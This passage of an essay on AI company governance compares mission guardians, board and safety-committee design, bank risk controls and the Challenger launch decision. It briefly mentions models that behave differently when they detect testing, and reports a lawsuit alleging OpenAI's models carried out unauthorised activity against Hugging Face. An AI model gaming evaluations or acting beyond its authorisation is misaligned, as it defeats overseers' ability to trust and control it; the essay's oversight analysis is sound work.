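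Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the commercial arm and return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026). In principle, then, a lawsuit could have done what the directors failed to do. But outsiders had to bring these claims within three years, and much of the most revealing evidence about OpenAI emerged only at the trial.

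### Ben & Jerry's against its owner

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To close the deal, it agreed that Ben & Jerry's would have an 11-member board. Unilever filled two seats, and the nine independent directors chose their own successors. The board looked after the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and could block any trademark licence it reasonably thought would damage the brand. Unilever kept control of money and operations, and appointed the chief executive, who directed all the staff.

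For two decades, the two sides settled their disputes in private. The directors say Unilever dropped a plan to close a factory in Vermont in 2008 after they objected.

In July 2021, the directors of Ben & Jerry's decided to stop sales of its ice cream in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Avi Zinger, who had made and sold the ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, could not stop selling it there because Israeli law forbids sellers to discriminate by location. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a promise that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors had not agreed to this, but they did not control the company's website, so they issued their objection through NBC.

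At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Lawsuits followed in Israel and the United States. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) gives a loss of $20 to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure isolates the effect of the boycott, since Unilever also published disappointing results that July. Its chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but by then an activist investor had joined the board and other shareholders were unhappy with the company's performance.

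In June 2022, Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the rights he needed to run the business permanently, including the Hebrew trademarks. The directors sued. In a later settlement, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian growers. This was much less than the directors wanted, and in 2024 they went back to court over whether Unilever was keeping its promises.

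Unilever spun off its ice-cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, in 2025. The new owner, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, imposed a nine-year term limit on Ben & Jerry's directors that counted past service, which forced out the board's chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the owner's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees. The former directors are challenging the changes. If those changes stand, the directors' right to choose their own successors depended on the owner being unable to rewrite the bylaws.

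### Do mission guardians do too much or too little?

Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians can do too much. Because benefit to humanity is so hard to measure, a company cannot pay guardians for pursuing the mission well. If guardians also choose their own successors, nobody can dismiss them for pursuing it badly. Guardians may then harm investors and defeat their own purpose. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and think it happened at Ben & Jerry's, where the disputed sales became permanent, and at OpenAI, where Altman stayed, most of the guardians left, and prominent researchers who cared about safety later left too. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

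The more common criticism is that guardians do too little. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, takes the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the way market pressure makes companies drop their social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a public company and raise its profits by running it less ethically. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not change the result, so even shareholders who dislike the plan sell. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore run the company less ethically before any bidder arrives.

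OpenAI and Anthropic built defences against shareholders, but the chapter argues that employees and suppliers are a greater danger when they both own shares and control something the company can't replace. OpenAI's staff had skills that rivals badly wanted, and many had shares they hoped to sell. After the board dismissed Altman, outside investors began to withdraw from a planned purchase of those shares, and some considered valuing them at zero. Microsoft supplied the computing power, and Altman had once said OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed without it.

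The chapter describes its account of what happened inside OpenAI as speculation, and money was not everyone's motive for signing the employees' letter. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety there, testified in 2026 that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise move to Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Many others had simply heard no good reason for the dismissal.

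OpenAI's crisis fits both theories, but amoral drift explains better why the dismissal failed. The directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman, but people with shares and scarce resources made them reverse the decision. The guardians certainly did "too much" if that means putting investors at risk, but the investors did not lose their money in the end. In February 2024, Thrive bought employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. It is also hard to show that the dismissal made OpenAI less safe, since that depends on what Altman and the researchers would have done without it.

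Ben & Jerry's is a better example of guardians doing too much. But Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott went beyond the company's historical social mission, which its charter described as nonpartisan. If they are right, the directors got into trouble by departing from their mission, and a more precise charter might have restrained them. Anthropic has had no public crisis, which could mean that its design works, that its guardians do very little, or only that the company is young.

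Three companies are far too few to settle the argument. Even if they were independent draws from the same population, two failures out of three would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 99 per cent for the failure rate. The companies also differ, since OpenAI inherited its structure from its years as a charity, while Ben & Jerry's guardians never had full control of the company. Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always fail. They doubt OpenAI will have another such crisis soon, since its current directors presumably got their seats because others expected them to behave differently. Over the next few years, then, OpenAI's directors are more likely to fail by doing too little than by causing another crisis.

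Hershey and Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, each sell shares to the public and answer to a charitable trust or foundation. They show that a foundation can control a successful company for a long time, but not that it can make the company give up a profitable product over the objections of investors and staff, because both foundations want their company to make money. The Hershey Trust uses the profits to run a school, and its trustees would breach their duty if they let directors sacrifice those profits for other goals. The Novo Nordisk Foundation mostly spends its income on medical research and other good causes. Patagonia and Bosch are also poor comparisons, because they have no outside investors to object.

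### Letting investors remove the guardians

Fried and Reiter propose a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of shareholders end the arrangement. They base it on the original design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, although it is less clear who can overrule the trustees now. They expect any company that installs guardians in future to include a kill switch.

The argument for letting investors remove the guardians is that guardians who know they can lose their positions will avoid extreme or eccentric decisions. Fried and Reiter also expect investors to leave the guardians alone in a real emergency, for fear of public criticism or government intervention. This second expectation is doubtful, because people will usually still be disputing the evidence of danger when the board has to decide, and investors with billions at stake will have a motive to doubt it.

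The power to remove guardians can also influence them without being used. Fried told Gioino that he expects guardians to back off if investors strongly dislike their plans. That would have saved Unilever a great deal of trouble. But the main reason to have a guardian is to stop a dangerous release that would be very profitable, and a guardian who backs off whenever investors object cannot do that. Fried and Reiter accept that removal powers make guardians more likely to do too little.

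OpenAI has a weaker version that may be a better one to copy. Holders of two thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of OpenAI Group's directors in any 12 months, but the Foundation chooses the replacements. Fried and Reiter think this power is weak. That is mostly an advantage for safety, because investors could remove a director who had become obsessed with a private cause but could not take over the board or reverse its decisions. The rule would be safer still if removing directors could not lift a halt already placed on an AI model. It would not help if all the guardians were wrong at once, but that seems an acceptable drawback at a company whose mistakes could harm people who own no shares in it.

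### Preparing before a confrontation

OpenAI's directors could have done several things before 17 November 2023 that would have made their decision more likely to last.

OpenAI's directors could have prepared reasons they were willing to publish before they dismissed Sam Altman. They said he was "not consistently candid", which left 770 employees to guess what he had done, and many of them trusted him more than they trusted the board. A complaint about a pattern of behaviour is hard to explain quickly, because each incident may look trivial alone. Directors should write down incidents as they happen, with dates and documents, and put serious ones to the chief executive in writing. Before they act, they need a statement with a few concrete examples that their lawyers have approved.

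A board also needs its own lawyers, with a budget that management can't withhold. The company's general counsel normally works for the chief executive, so they can't easily advise the board on dismissing that person. When Kwon told the directors that they were breaching their duties, they needed independent advice on whether he was right. Lawyers could also have planned a short, fair inquiry. The directors had some reason for secrecy, because warning Altman would have given him time to rally support. But they could have put him on paid leave and heard his answer within days, before making a final decision.

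A dismissed chief executive's successor has to know the reasons for the dismissal and agree with them. OpenAI's board appointed two interim chief executives in three days, and the first joined the campaign to bring Altman back. A board should have at least one candidate who has seen the evidence and promised to stay through a difficult month. If no credible person will promise this, the directors should take it as a sign that the dismissal may fail.

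The board should be ready to tell employees on the first day whether their jobs are safe and whether a planned share sale will go ahead, and it should call the largest investors before they read the news. Other preparations have to start years earlier. If a company buys computing power from several suppliers, under contracts that continue when the chief executive changes, no single supplier can block a change of leadership. Paying staff partly in shares that depend on safety targets would weaken their interest in a quick launch. However, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that someone has to measure safety fairly, and that shares which vest after three years do little about harms that appear after ten.

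A board should also be ready to use powers other than dismissal. Directors can demand documents, require their approval for major releases, limit what the chief executive may sign or appoint an independent chair. OpenAI's safety committee can now halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Employees are much less likely to resign over a six-week delay than over the loss of a popular leader, and the board can reverse course if the delay turns out to be a mistake. Using these smaller powers regularly also gets managers used to refusals, so that one in a crisis doesn't look like a coup. Ben & Jerry's directors apparently saved a factory by objecting quietly, but had much less success when they announced a boycott they could not carry out.

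## Choosing directors and setting up a safety committee

Directors can use their smaller powers well only if they understand what they are refusing, have time to read about it and can risk annoying management. A company determines much of this when it picks its directors and writes the rules for its safety committee, the board committee that oversees the risks of its AI systems. Researchers have studied the make-up of boards for decades, but most of them asked whether it affects profit, so their results apply only indirectly to safety.

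### Independent directors and company performance

Investors and stock exchanges usually call for independent directors to fix a weak board. *Meta-analytic reviews of board composition, leadership structure, and financial performance* (Dalton, Daily and colleagues, 1998) combined 54 studies of board composition and 31 studies of whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and found little sign that either was systematically related to financial performance. *Board composition and financial performance* (Rhoades, Rechner and Sundaramurthy, 2000) combined 37 studies and found a small positive relation between the share of outside directors and financial performance.

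These averages do not prove that independence is useless. Companies choose their own boards, and poor performance may lead them to add outside directors. In *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002), Bhagat and Black found that unprofitable American companies made their boards more independent, but found no evidence that profits then recovered. Because struggling companies add outsiders, the averages make independent boards look worse than they are.

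Outside directors can also help some companies and harm others, so that the effects cancel out. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) studied companies that had to add outside directors under American rules adopted after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily learn about and got worse at those they found hard to understand. The researchers judged this from how many analysts followed a company and how well they forecast its profits. AI companies probably belong in the second group, because their work is specialised and much of it is secret.

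Profit is a poor measure of safety oversight. A committee that stops a dangerous release reduces this year's revenue, but the accounts don't show the disaster it prevented. If each careless board had a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe every year, about 90 per cent of them would get through a ten-year study without one, and would look more profitable than their careful rivals.

*Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) examined 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that firms with more independent boards had worse share returns during the crisis. This was partly because those boards raised more new capital, which protected lenders at the expense of existing shareholders. A regulator trying to prevent bank failures might have welcomed the extra capital.

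Research on fraud comes closer to the task of a safety committee. *An Empirical Analysis of the Relation Between the Board of Director Composition and Financial Statement Fraud* (Beasley, 1996) compared 75 companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 similar companies that had not. Outsiders made up about 50 per cent of the boards at the fraudulent companies and 65 per cent at the others. Having an audit committee made no significant difference. Executives inclined to fraud may have avoided appointing outsiders, so the comparison cannot show that outsiders prevented it, but the audit committee result is a reason not to assume that creating a safety committee is enough.

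### What banks' risk committees can teach

Banks offer better evidence because they measure their losses and have long employed people to limit them. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of the strength of risk management at just over 70 large listed American banking groups. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that person was a senior executive among the five best paid, and if the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if its board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with finance experience.

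Banks with high scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower "tail risk", which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average return on a bank's worst 5 per cent of trading days. High scores went with lower tail risk across the longer period from 1995 to 2010 as well.

A cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and make safer loans, in which case the officer would account for little of the reduction in risk. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in culture. Their method does not rule out that a bank became more cautious and so strengthened its risk team and cut its risks at the same time. The study is still the best large-scale evidence that internal risk controls reduce dangerous exposure, although banks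 know far more about how often loans go bad than any AI company knows about how often catastrophes happen.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks did better in the crisis when the risk officer reported directly to the board rather than to the chief executive. The usual measures of good governance, including board independence, were mostly not associated with better performance.

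### Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software that relied on a single sensor pushed the nose down. Nearly all of Boeing's directors counted as independent, and a few knew the industry well, including one who had run an aircraft-engine business and another who had run an airline.

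Shareholders sued Boeing's directors. Under Delaware law, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to their attention, and must respond to the warnings it produces. In September 2021, the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the main claim to proceed. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss the subject regularly, and management had no duty to report on it. The audit committee dealt mostly with financial risk. After the first crash, the directors treated it largely as a public relations and legal problem, and left the aircraft in service.

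At that stage, the judge had to assume that the shareholders' factual claims were true, and the case settled before trial. Insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and the company agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. Boeing had already created a safety committee in 2019. An earlier committee might not have caught the faulty software, but it would have had a duty to ask about it. The same legal duty applies at AI companies, and shareholders who sue under it do not need the minimum stake required for a claim about balancing public benefit.

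Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee and still failed. The bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Its chief risk officer stepped down that April, and the bank took about eight months to replace her. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

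The vacancy left nobody senior whose main job was to insist on a remedy. It did not cause the collapse by itself, because the bank had bought many of the bonds while it still had a risk officer. The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also criticised the directors for failing to hold management to account. In April 2022, when the bank's model showed that it was exceeding a risk limit, managers changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits. This lowered the measured risk, although the bank still held the same bonds. Executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk.

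The bank reported that its risk committee met 18 times in 2022, which would have counted in its favour on Ellul and Yerramilli's index. Frequent meetings are easy to count, but they don't help much if the members accept a convenient assumption or have no strong official to challenge it.

### Choosing the members

The evidence doesn't support a single ideal board size. Yermack (1996) studied 452 large American industrial companies and found that investors valued those with smaller boards more highly. Dalton and colleagues (1999) combined 131 samples and found that companies with larger boards tended to perform better. A board needs enough outsiders to fill its committees without putting anyone on too many, which suggests roughly seven to eleven members for a large AI company.

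A safety committee should have at least three members, and five would be safer. Under Delaware's default rule, more than half of a committee's members must attend before it can act. If each member has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, and these chances are independent, a committee of two can act 81 per cent of the time. With three members the figure is 97 per cent, and with five it is 99 per cent. A committee of four can act 95 per cent of the time, less often than a committee of three, because three of its four members must attend.

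At least two members should have enough technical knowledge to read a test report and see what the testers left out, because Duchin and colleagues' results suggest that outsiders who cannot follow the work may do harm. If only one member has this knowledge, nobody else can check that person's judgement. But expertise does not guarantee caution. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks whose independent directors knew more about finance took greater risks before the crisis and did worse during it. Banks that wanted to take risks may have recruited such directors. Either way, an AI company should look for people with experience in finding failures, not only in building products.

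OpenAI has recruited directors with several kinds of expertise. In July 2026 it added David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to its boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Bank executives know how to run audits and manage a stock-market listing, and may know a good deal about risk controls. But they cannot be expected to notice that a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

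A company should appoint at least one safety committee member who can treat the committee as a main job, and limit the other commitments of the rest. In *Distracted directors*, Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel (2014) isolated the effect of directors' busyness by studying the deaths of board members and chief executives. After a death, the surviving directors have more work at that company and less time for the other boards on which they sit. Share prices at those other companies fell. An AI safety committee has more work than most committees. If a company makes ten major releases a year, and each takes two days of reading and a day of questions, members need 30 days a year for these reviews, before they deal with any incidents.

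**Pay and shareholdings.** Shareholders often like directors to own stock, so that both gain when the company does well. On a safety committee this is a disadvantage, because a member with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a delay cut the price by 10 per cent. The evidence that ownership improves performance is also weak. *Meta-analyses of financial performance and equity* (Dalton, Daily and colleagues, 2003) found little systematic relation between the two. A fixed cash fee is better, though a very large one could make members afraid to lose their seats. The executives who brief the committee will still have a lot of money at stake. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) put the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average.

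**Term length.** New directors need time to learn, and long-serving ones may become too comfortable with management. *Zombie Board* (Huang and Hilary, 2018) found that company value and profits first rose with directors' average tenure and then fell. A non-renewable term of about six years would give members time to learn the work and no reason to please anyone to get reappointed. Members' terms should end in different years. Any new limit should apply only to future appointments, since the owner of Ben & Jerry's used a retroactive limit to force out three directors.

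Chief executives should not choose the people who supervise them. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, found that companies appointed fewer independent directors when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or no such committee existed. Share prices also responded less favourably when those companies did appoint independent directors. Anthropic keeps its chief executive off the nominating committee, but his sister sits on it. The safest arrangement would let only outside directors, or a mission guardian, select safety committee members.

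### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's safety committee at first had little independence. Sam Altman sat on the original version, which OpenAI set up to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). By the time Zico Kolter joined, OpenAI had also added its own technical experts. In September 2024, the company replaced it with a committee of four: Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reported that the new committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns.

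OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring made its safety committee's powers firmer. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed to a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards and halt a release.

Under OpenAI's safety framework, management still decides first: an internal advisory group assesses a model, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether it is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The committee then has to notice a bad decision and intervene, which requires information. The memorandum entitles Kolter to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives the information that board regularly gets, plus any further information it gets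 about safety.

This right is generous, but if managers never send an alarming result to the board, they need not send it to Kolter either. Another clause partly fills that gap by requiring the company to give the Foundation reasonable access to its staff, research and models free of charge. The Foundation's board settles disagreements about how much access is reasonable, but most of its members also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

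It is unclear whether the committee has enough staff of its own. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group that has often criticised OpenAI, said in the Associated Press article *Who is Zico Kolter?* that he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire staff. The Financial Times later reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If a committee depends on employees for its evidence, management can weaken it by reorganising those employees, without changing the committee's charter.

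Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment work from 2017 to 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, but the OpenAI Foundation described him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. This makes him more independent than a full seat on both boards would. He also advises the American government's AI testing centre, but has withdrawn from matters there involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

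Christiano takes AI risk seriously. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he described a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, and put the overall risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He called these figures subjective. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and wanted outsiders to judge AI developers by verifiable behaviour and results.

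Outsiders cannot yet judge the committee that way. In 2025, Kolter told the Associated Press that it could request delays but, citing confidentiality, declined to say whether it had ever halted or modified a release. Some secrecy is justified, since a report might describe a security weakness or discourage members from speaking frankly. But if the committee discloses nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it is forceful or has approved everything.

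OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). This shows that the company can stop a release, but not whether the committee made it do so. Safety problems can also arise well before a release. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to contain experimental systems. The case centred on its models' unauthorised activity against the AI platform Hugging Face that July. OpenAI disputes the allegations, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. On the day of the lawsuit, it announced that outside researchers would evaluate its models.

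### The committees at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026): Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither works for Anthropic, and Narasimhan comes from an industry with long experience of testing dangerous products before selling them. But neither is an AI researcher, and Narasimhan has a very demanding job at Novartis. Under Delaware's default rule, the committee also cannot act if either member is absent.

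Its power over releases is also less clear than that of OpenAI's committee. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus to defer to the board on such questions.

The board committees that Alphabet and Meta described to shareholders in 2025 did not include one devoted to AI safety. Alphabet's audit and compliance committee oversaw major risks as well as the accounts, much as Boeing's audit committee had. Google DeepMind's safety framework sends plans for handling dangerous capabilities to internal councils run by managers. Meta had an audit and risk committee and another for privacy and product compliance, but its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) left release decisions to senior managers. These arrangements may change, because both companies signed the White House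 Accord of September 2026, which calls for a board committee.

| | Members | Power over a release | Access to staff and documents | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Kolter and Christiano, with three other directors as of 2025 | Can require safeguards or halt it | The chair gets the company board's papers. The Foundation gets reasonable access to staff and models | Formal powers, but not how often the committee uses them |
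| Anthropic | Narasimhan and Liddell | No explicit mandate that Frazier had seen | Not clear | Members |
| Alphabet | Audit and compliance committee (2025) | No specific power to halt AI models | General powers of a board committee | General duties |
| Meta | Audit and risk committee, privacy and product committee (2025) | No specific power to halt AI models | General powers of a board committee | General duties |

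Meta's privacy committee is a useful precedent. The Federal Trade Commission required it in a 2019 settlement. An independent nominating committee chooses its members, and only a supermajority can dismiss them. A regulator can therefore create a partly protected committee even at a company whose founder controls the votes, and could do the same for AI safety.

### What the charter should contain

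A committee's charter is the document that sets out its duties and powers. The failures at these companies suggest the following terms:

- The committee oversees training, testing and use inside the company as well as public release. OpenAI's models caused the Hugging Face incident without any launch for a committee to block.
- Safety is on the agenda of every regular board meeting, and managers must report on it even if they have no bad news. According to the complaint against Boeing's directors, management had no such duty.
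- The committee can halt an activity on its own authority, and management cannot resume it without the committee's consent. The charter states this plainly, so that nobody has to search a prospectus to find out who decides.
- It has three or five members, all from outside management, and at least two can assess the technical evidence themselves. OpenAI's first committee included the chief executive whose products it reviewed, and Anthropic's cannot afford a single absence.
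- Members receive a fixed cash fee and own no shares in the company. Silicon Valley Bank rewarded its executives for short-term returns, which is a poor incentive to copy in the people who supervise them.
- The head of risk reports to the committee, which must approve that person's appointment, pay and dismissal. A named deputy takes over on the first day of a vacancy, and no major release goes ahead until someone holds the job. Silicon Valley Bank went about eight months without a chief risk officer.
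- Management cannot change a risk threshold, or an assumption behind a test, without the committee's approval. Silicon Valley Bank made a breach of its limit disappear by changing an assumption about deposits.
- The committee has its own budget, a few staff of its own and the right to question any employee or read any document without asking management. The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether borrowed staff are still there.
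- Nobody can remove a member before the end of a term without published reasons and a supermajority of the outside directors. Ben & Jerry's directors lost their seats when the owner rewrote the rules.
- Once a year, the committee publishes how many releases it reviewed, delayed, changed and halted, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Zero halts could mean that staff fixed problems early, so the number of required changes matters too. Kolter could then answer the question he declined in 2025 without revealing what any member said.

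## Getting reliable information to the people who decide

A safety committee can halt a release only if it learns that something is wrong. Outside directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. Helen Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release through an employee's question, which suggests that what directors find out can depend heavily on chance.

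### How bad news gets lost

Managers shorten reports as they pass them up, and doubts are easy to cut because they make a summary longer and less clear. In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers prepared slides for NASA's managers on whether it could have broken the heat shield. One slide had a reassuring title about the test data, but according to its last lines, the foam was about 640 times larger than the pieces in those tests. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) thought a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that lives were at stake.

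Estimates of risk can also change as they move up an organization. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure would mean one loss in about 270 years of daily flights. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

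Some bad news never enters a report because staff fear for their careers. Of the 40 employees interviewed for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003), 85 per cent recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The sample was small, but AI companies give their staff unusually strong reasons for silence. In its exit papers, OpenAI threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. It dropped the threat in May 2024, after the news site Vox reported it.

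The more people a warning has to pass through, the more likely it is to be lost. If it must pass through four managers, and each forwards it intact 80 per cent of the time, it reaches the board about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). Adding a separate route through one equally reliable person raises this to about 88 per cent, provided the two routes fail independently. In practice, the same fear may block both routes, which would make the gain smaller.

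A warning can also reach a group undistorted and still fail if the group expects the person giving it to prove that disaster will follow. An engineer who sees a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe can't meet that standard, because the catastrophe probably won't happen.

### The Challenger launch decision

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the space shuttle's booster rockets in segments, with rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. Gas had damaged the rings on several flights. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in a memo to Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, that a failed joint could cost lives. That summer Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a formal constraint on launches because of the damage, then waived it for six flights in a row.

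Challenger was due to launch on the morning of 28 January 1986 after an exceptionally cold night in Florida. Thiokol's engineers expected the O-rings to be about 29°F (−2°C). The coldest rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F (12°C), and an unusually large amount of gas had leaked past them. Cold rubber springs back slowly, so the engineers feared the rings would not seal the joints in time. In a teleconference with NASA on the evening of 27 January, they recommended against launching below 53°F.

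Their charts gave weak support for a correct conclusion. They listed temperatures for only two damaged flights, at 53°F and 75°F, so temperature seemed hardly to matter. They also left out the flights without damage. NASA had recovered and examined the boosters from 23 earlier flights. Four had launched with joints colder than 65°F, and all four had O-ring damage, compared with only three of the 19 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four cold ones was C(19,3) / C(23,7), or about 1 in 250. Choosing the 65°F dividing line after seeing the data exaggerates the result somewhat, but a chart of all the flights would still have shown the pattern.

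NASA's managers challenged the recommendation hard. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by it, though he added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnie Thompson argued their case again, but Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision without the engineers, and Thiokol returned to the call recommending launch. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke up.

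Boisjoly later testified that the usual burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night its engineers had to show that it was not. Lund agreed that they had tried to prove the booster would fail and could not, but nobody could have proved that. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) used the data available before the launch to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F as at least 13 per cent. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2 per cent. With a 13 per cent chance of failure, launching would have been a terrible decision even though it was more likely to succeed than to fail.

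Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the two officials at the top of the approval chain, did not know about the engineers' objection, the launch constraint or the six waivers. Mulloy and his superior at Marshall, Stanley Reinartz, thought they had settled the objection at their own level. Moore and Aldrich spent part of the morning discussing ice on the launch pad, then approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing its crew of seven. The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by William Rogers, thought it highly unlikely that Moore and Aldrich would have approved the launch if they had known all the facts.

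In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers mostly followed NASA's rules, whereas the commission's account can leave the impression that reckless managers bullied honest engineers. In her account, the managers had accepted a little more damage after each safe return until it seemed normal. If she is right, replacing them with more scrupulous people would not have been enough. Someone with no responsibility for the launch schedule needed to hear the objection and be able to take it directly to Moore. NASA had safety staff, but the commission found that nobody had thought to invite any of them to the teleconference.

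### Three lines in an AI company

Banks and many other large companies try to get reliable information to decision-makers by dividing risk work into three lines: the people who run an activity, the people who check its risks, and auditors independent of both. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could do the same.

| Line | Who would sit in it | What they do | To whom they report |
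|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research leads and product managers, under the chief scientist or chief technology officer | Build the models, test them and manage their risks | Senior management, which informs the board |
| Second | The chief risk officer and risk team, with legal and compliance staff | Give expert help, and monitor and challenge the first line | The chief executive, with a separate line from the risk officer to the board's risk committee |
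| Third | The head of internal audit and their staff | Check whether the first two lines are doing their jobs | The board, usually through its audit committee |

Internal audit here means a permanent team inside the company that is independent of management. Suppose tests suggest that a model cannot break into a power company's network. The research lead reports the result. The risk officer asks whether the testers gave the model enough time, judges how much risk remains, and reports that judgment to the board. The head of audit then tells the board how far to trust it, after examining how the company chose its tests, whether the people who built the model also interpreted the results, and whether anyone ignored an awkward finding.

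Schuett also wants auditors to check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Because a pause would be very expensive, staff have a strong incentive to conclude that existing safeguards are adequate. Auditors could attend the meetings where staff reach that conclusion, interview the people involved and read the documents. At Thiokol, an auditor in the room could have told NASA's senior officials that the engineers still objected.

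Schuett advises against putting an AI company's safety researchers in the second line, because such teams rarely see risk management as their job. A researcher who invents a safeguard is also a poor choice to judge whether it works. In 2022, internal auditors at large technology companies mostly neglected AI's risks to society, and the smaller research companies did not seem to have any internal auditors.

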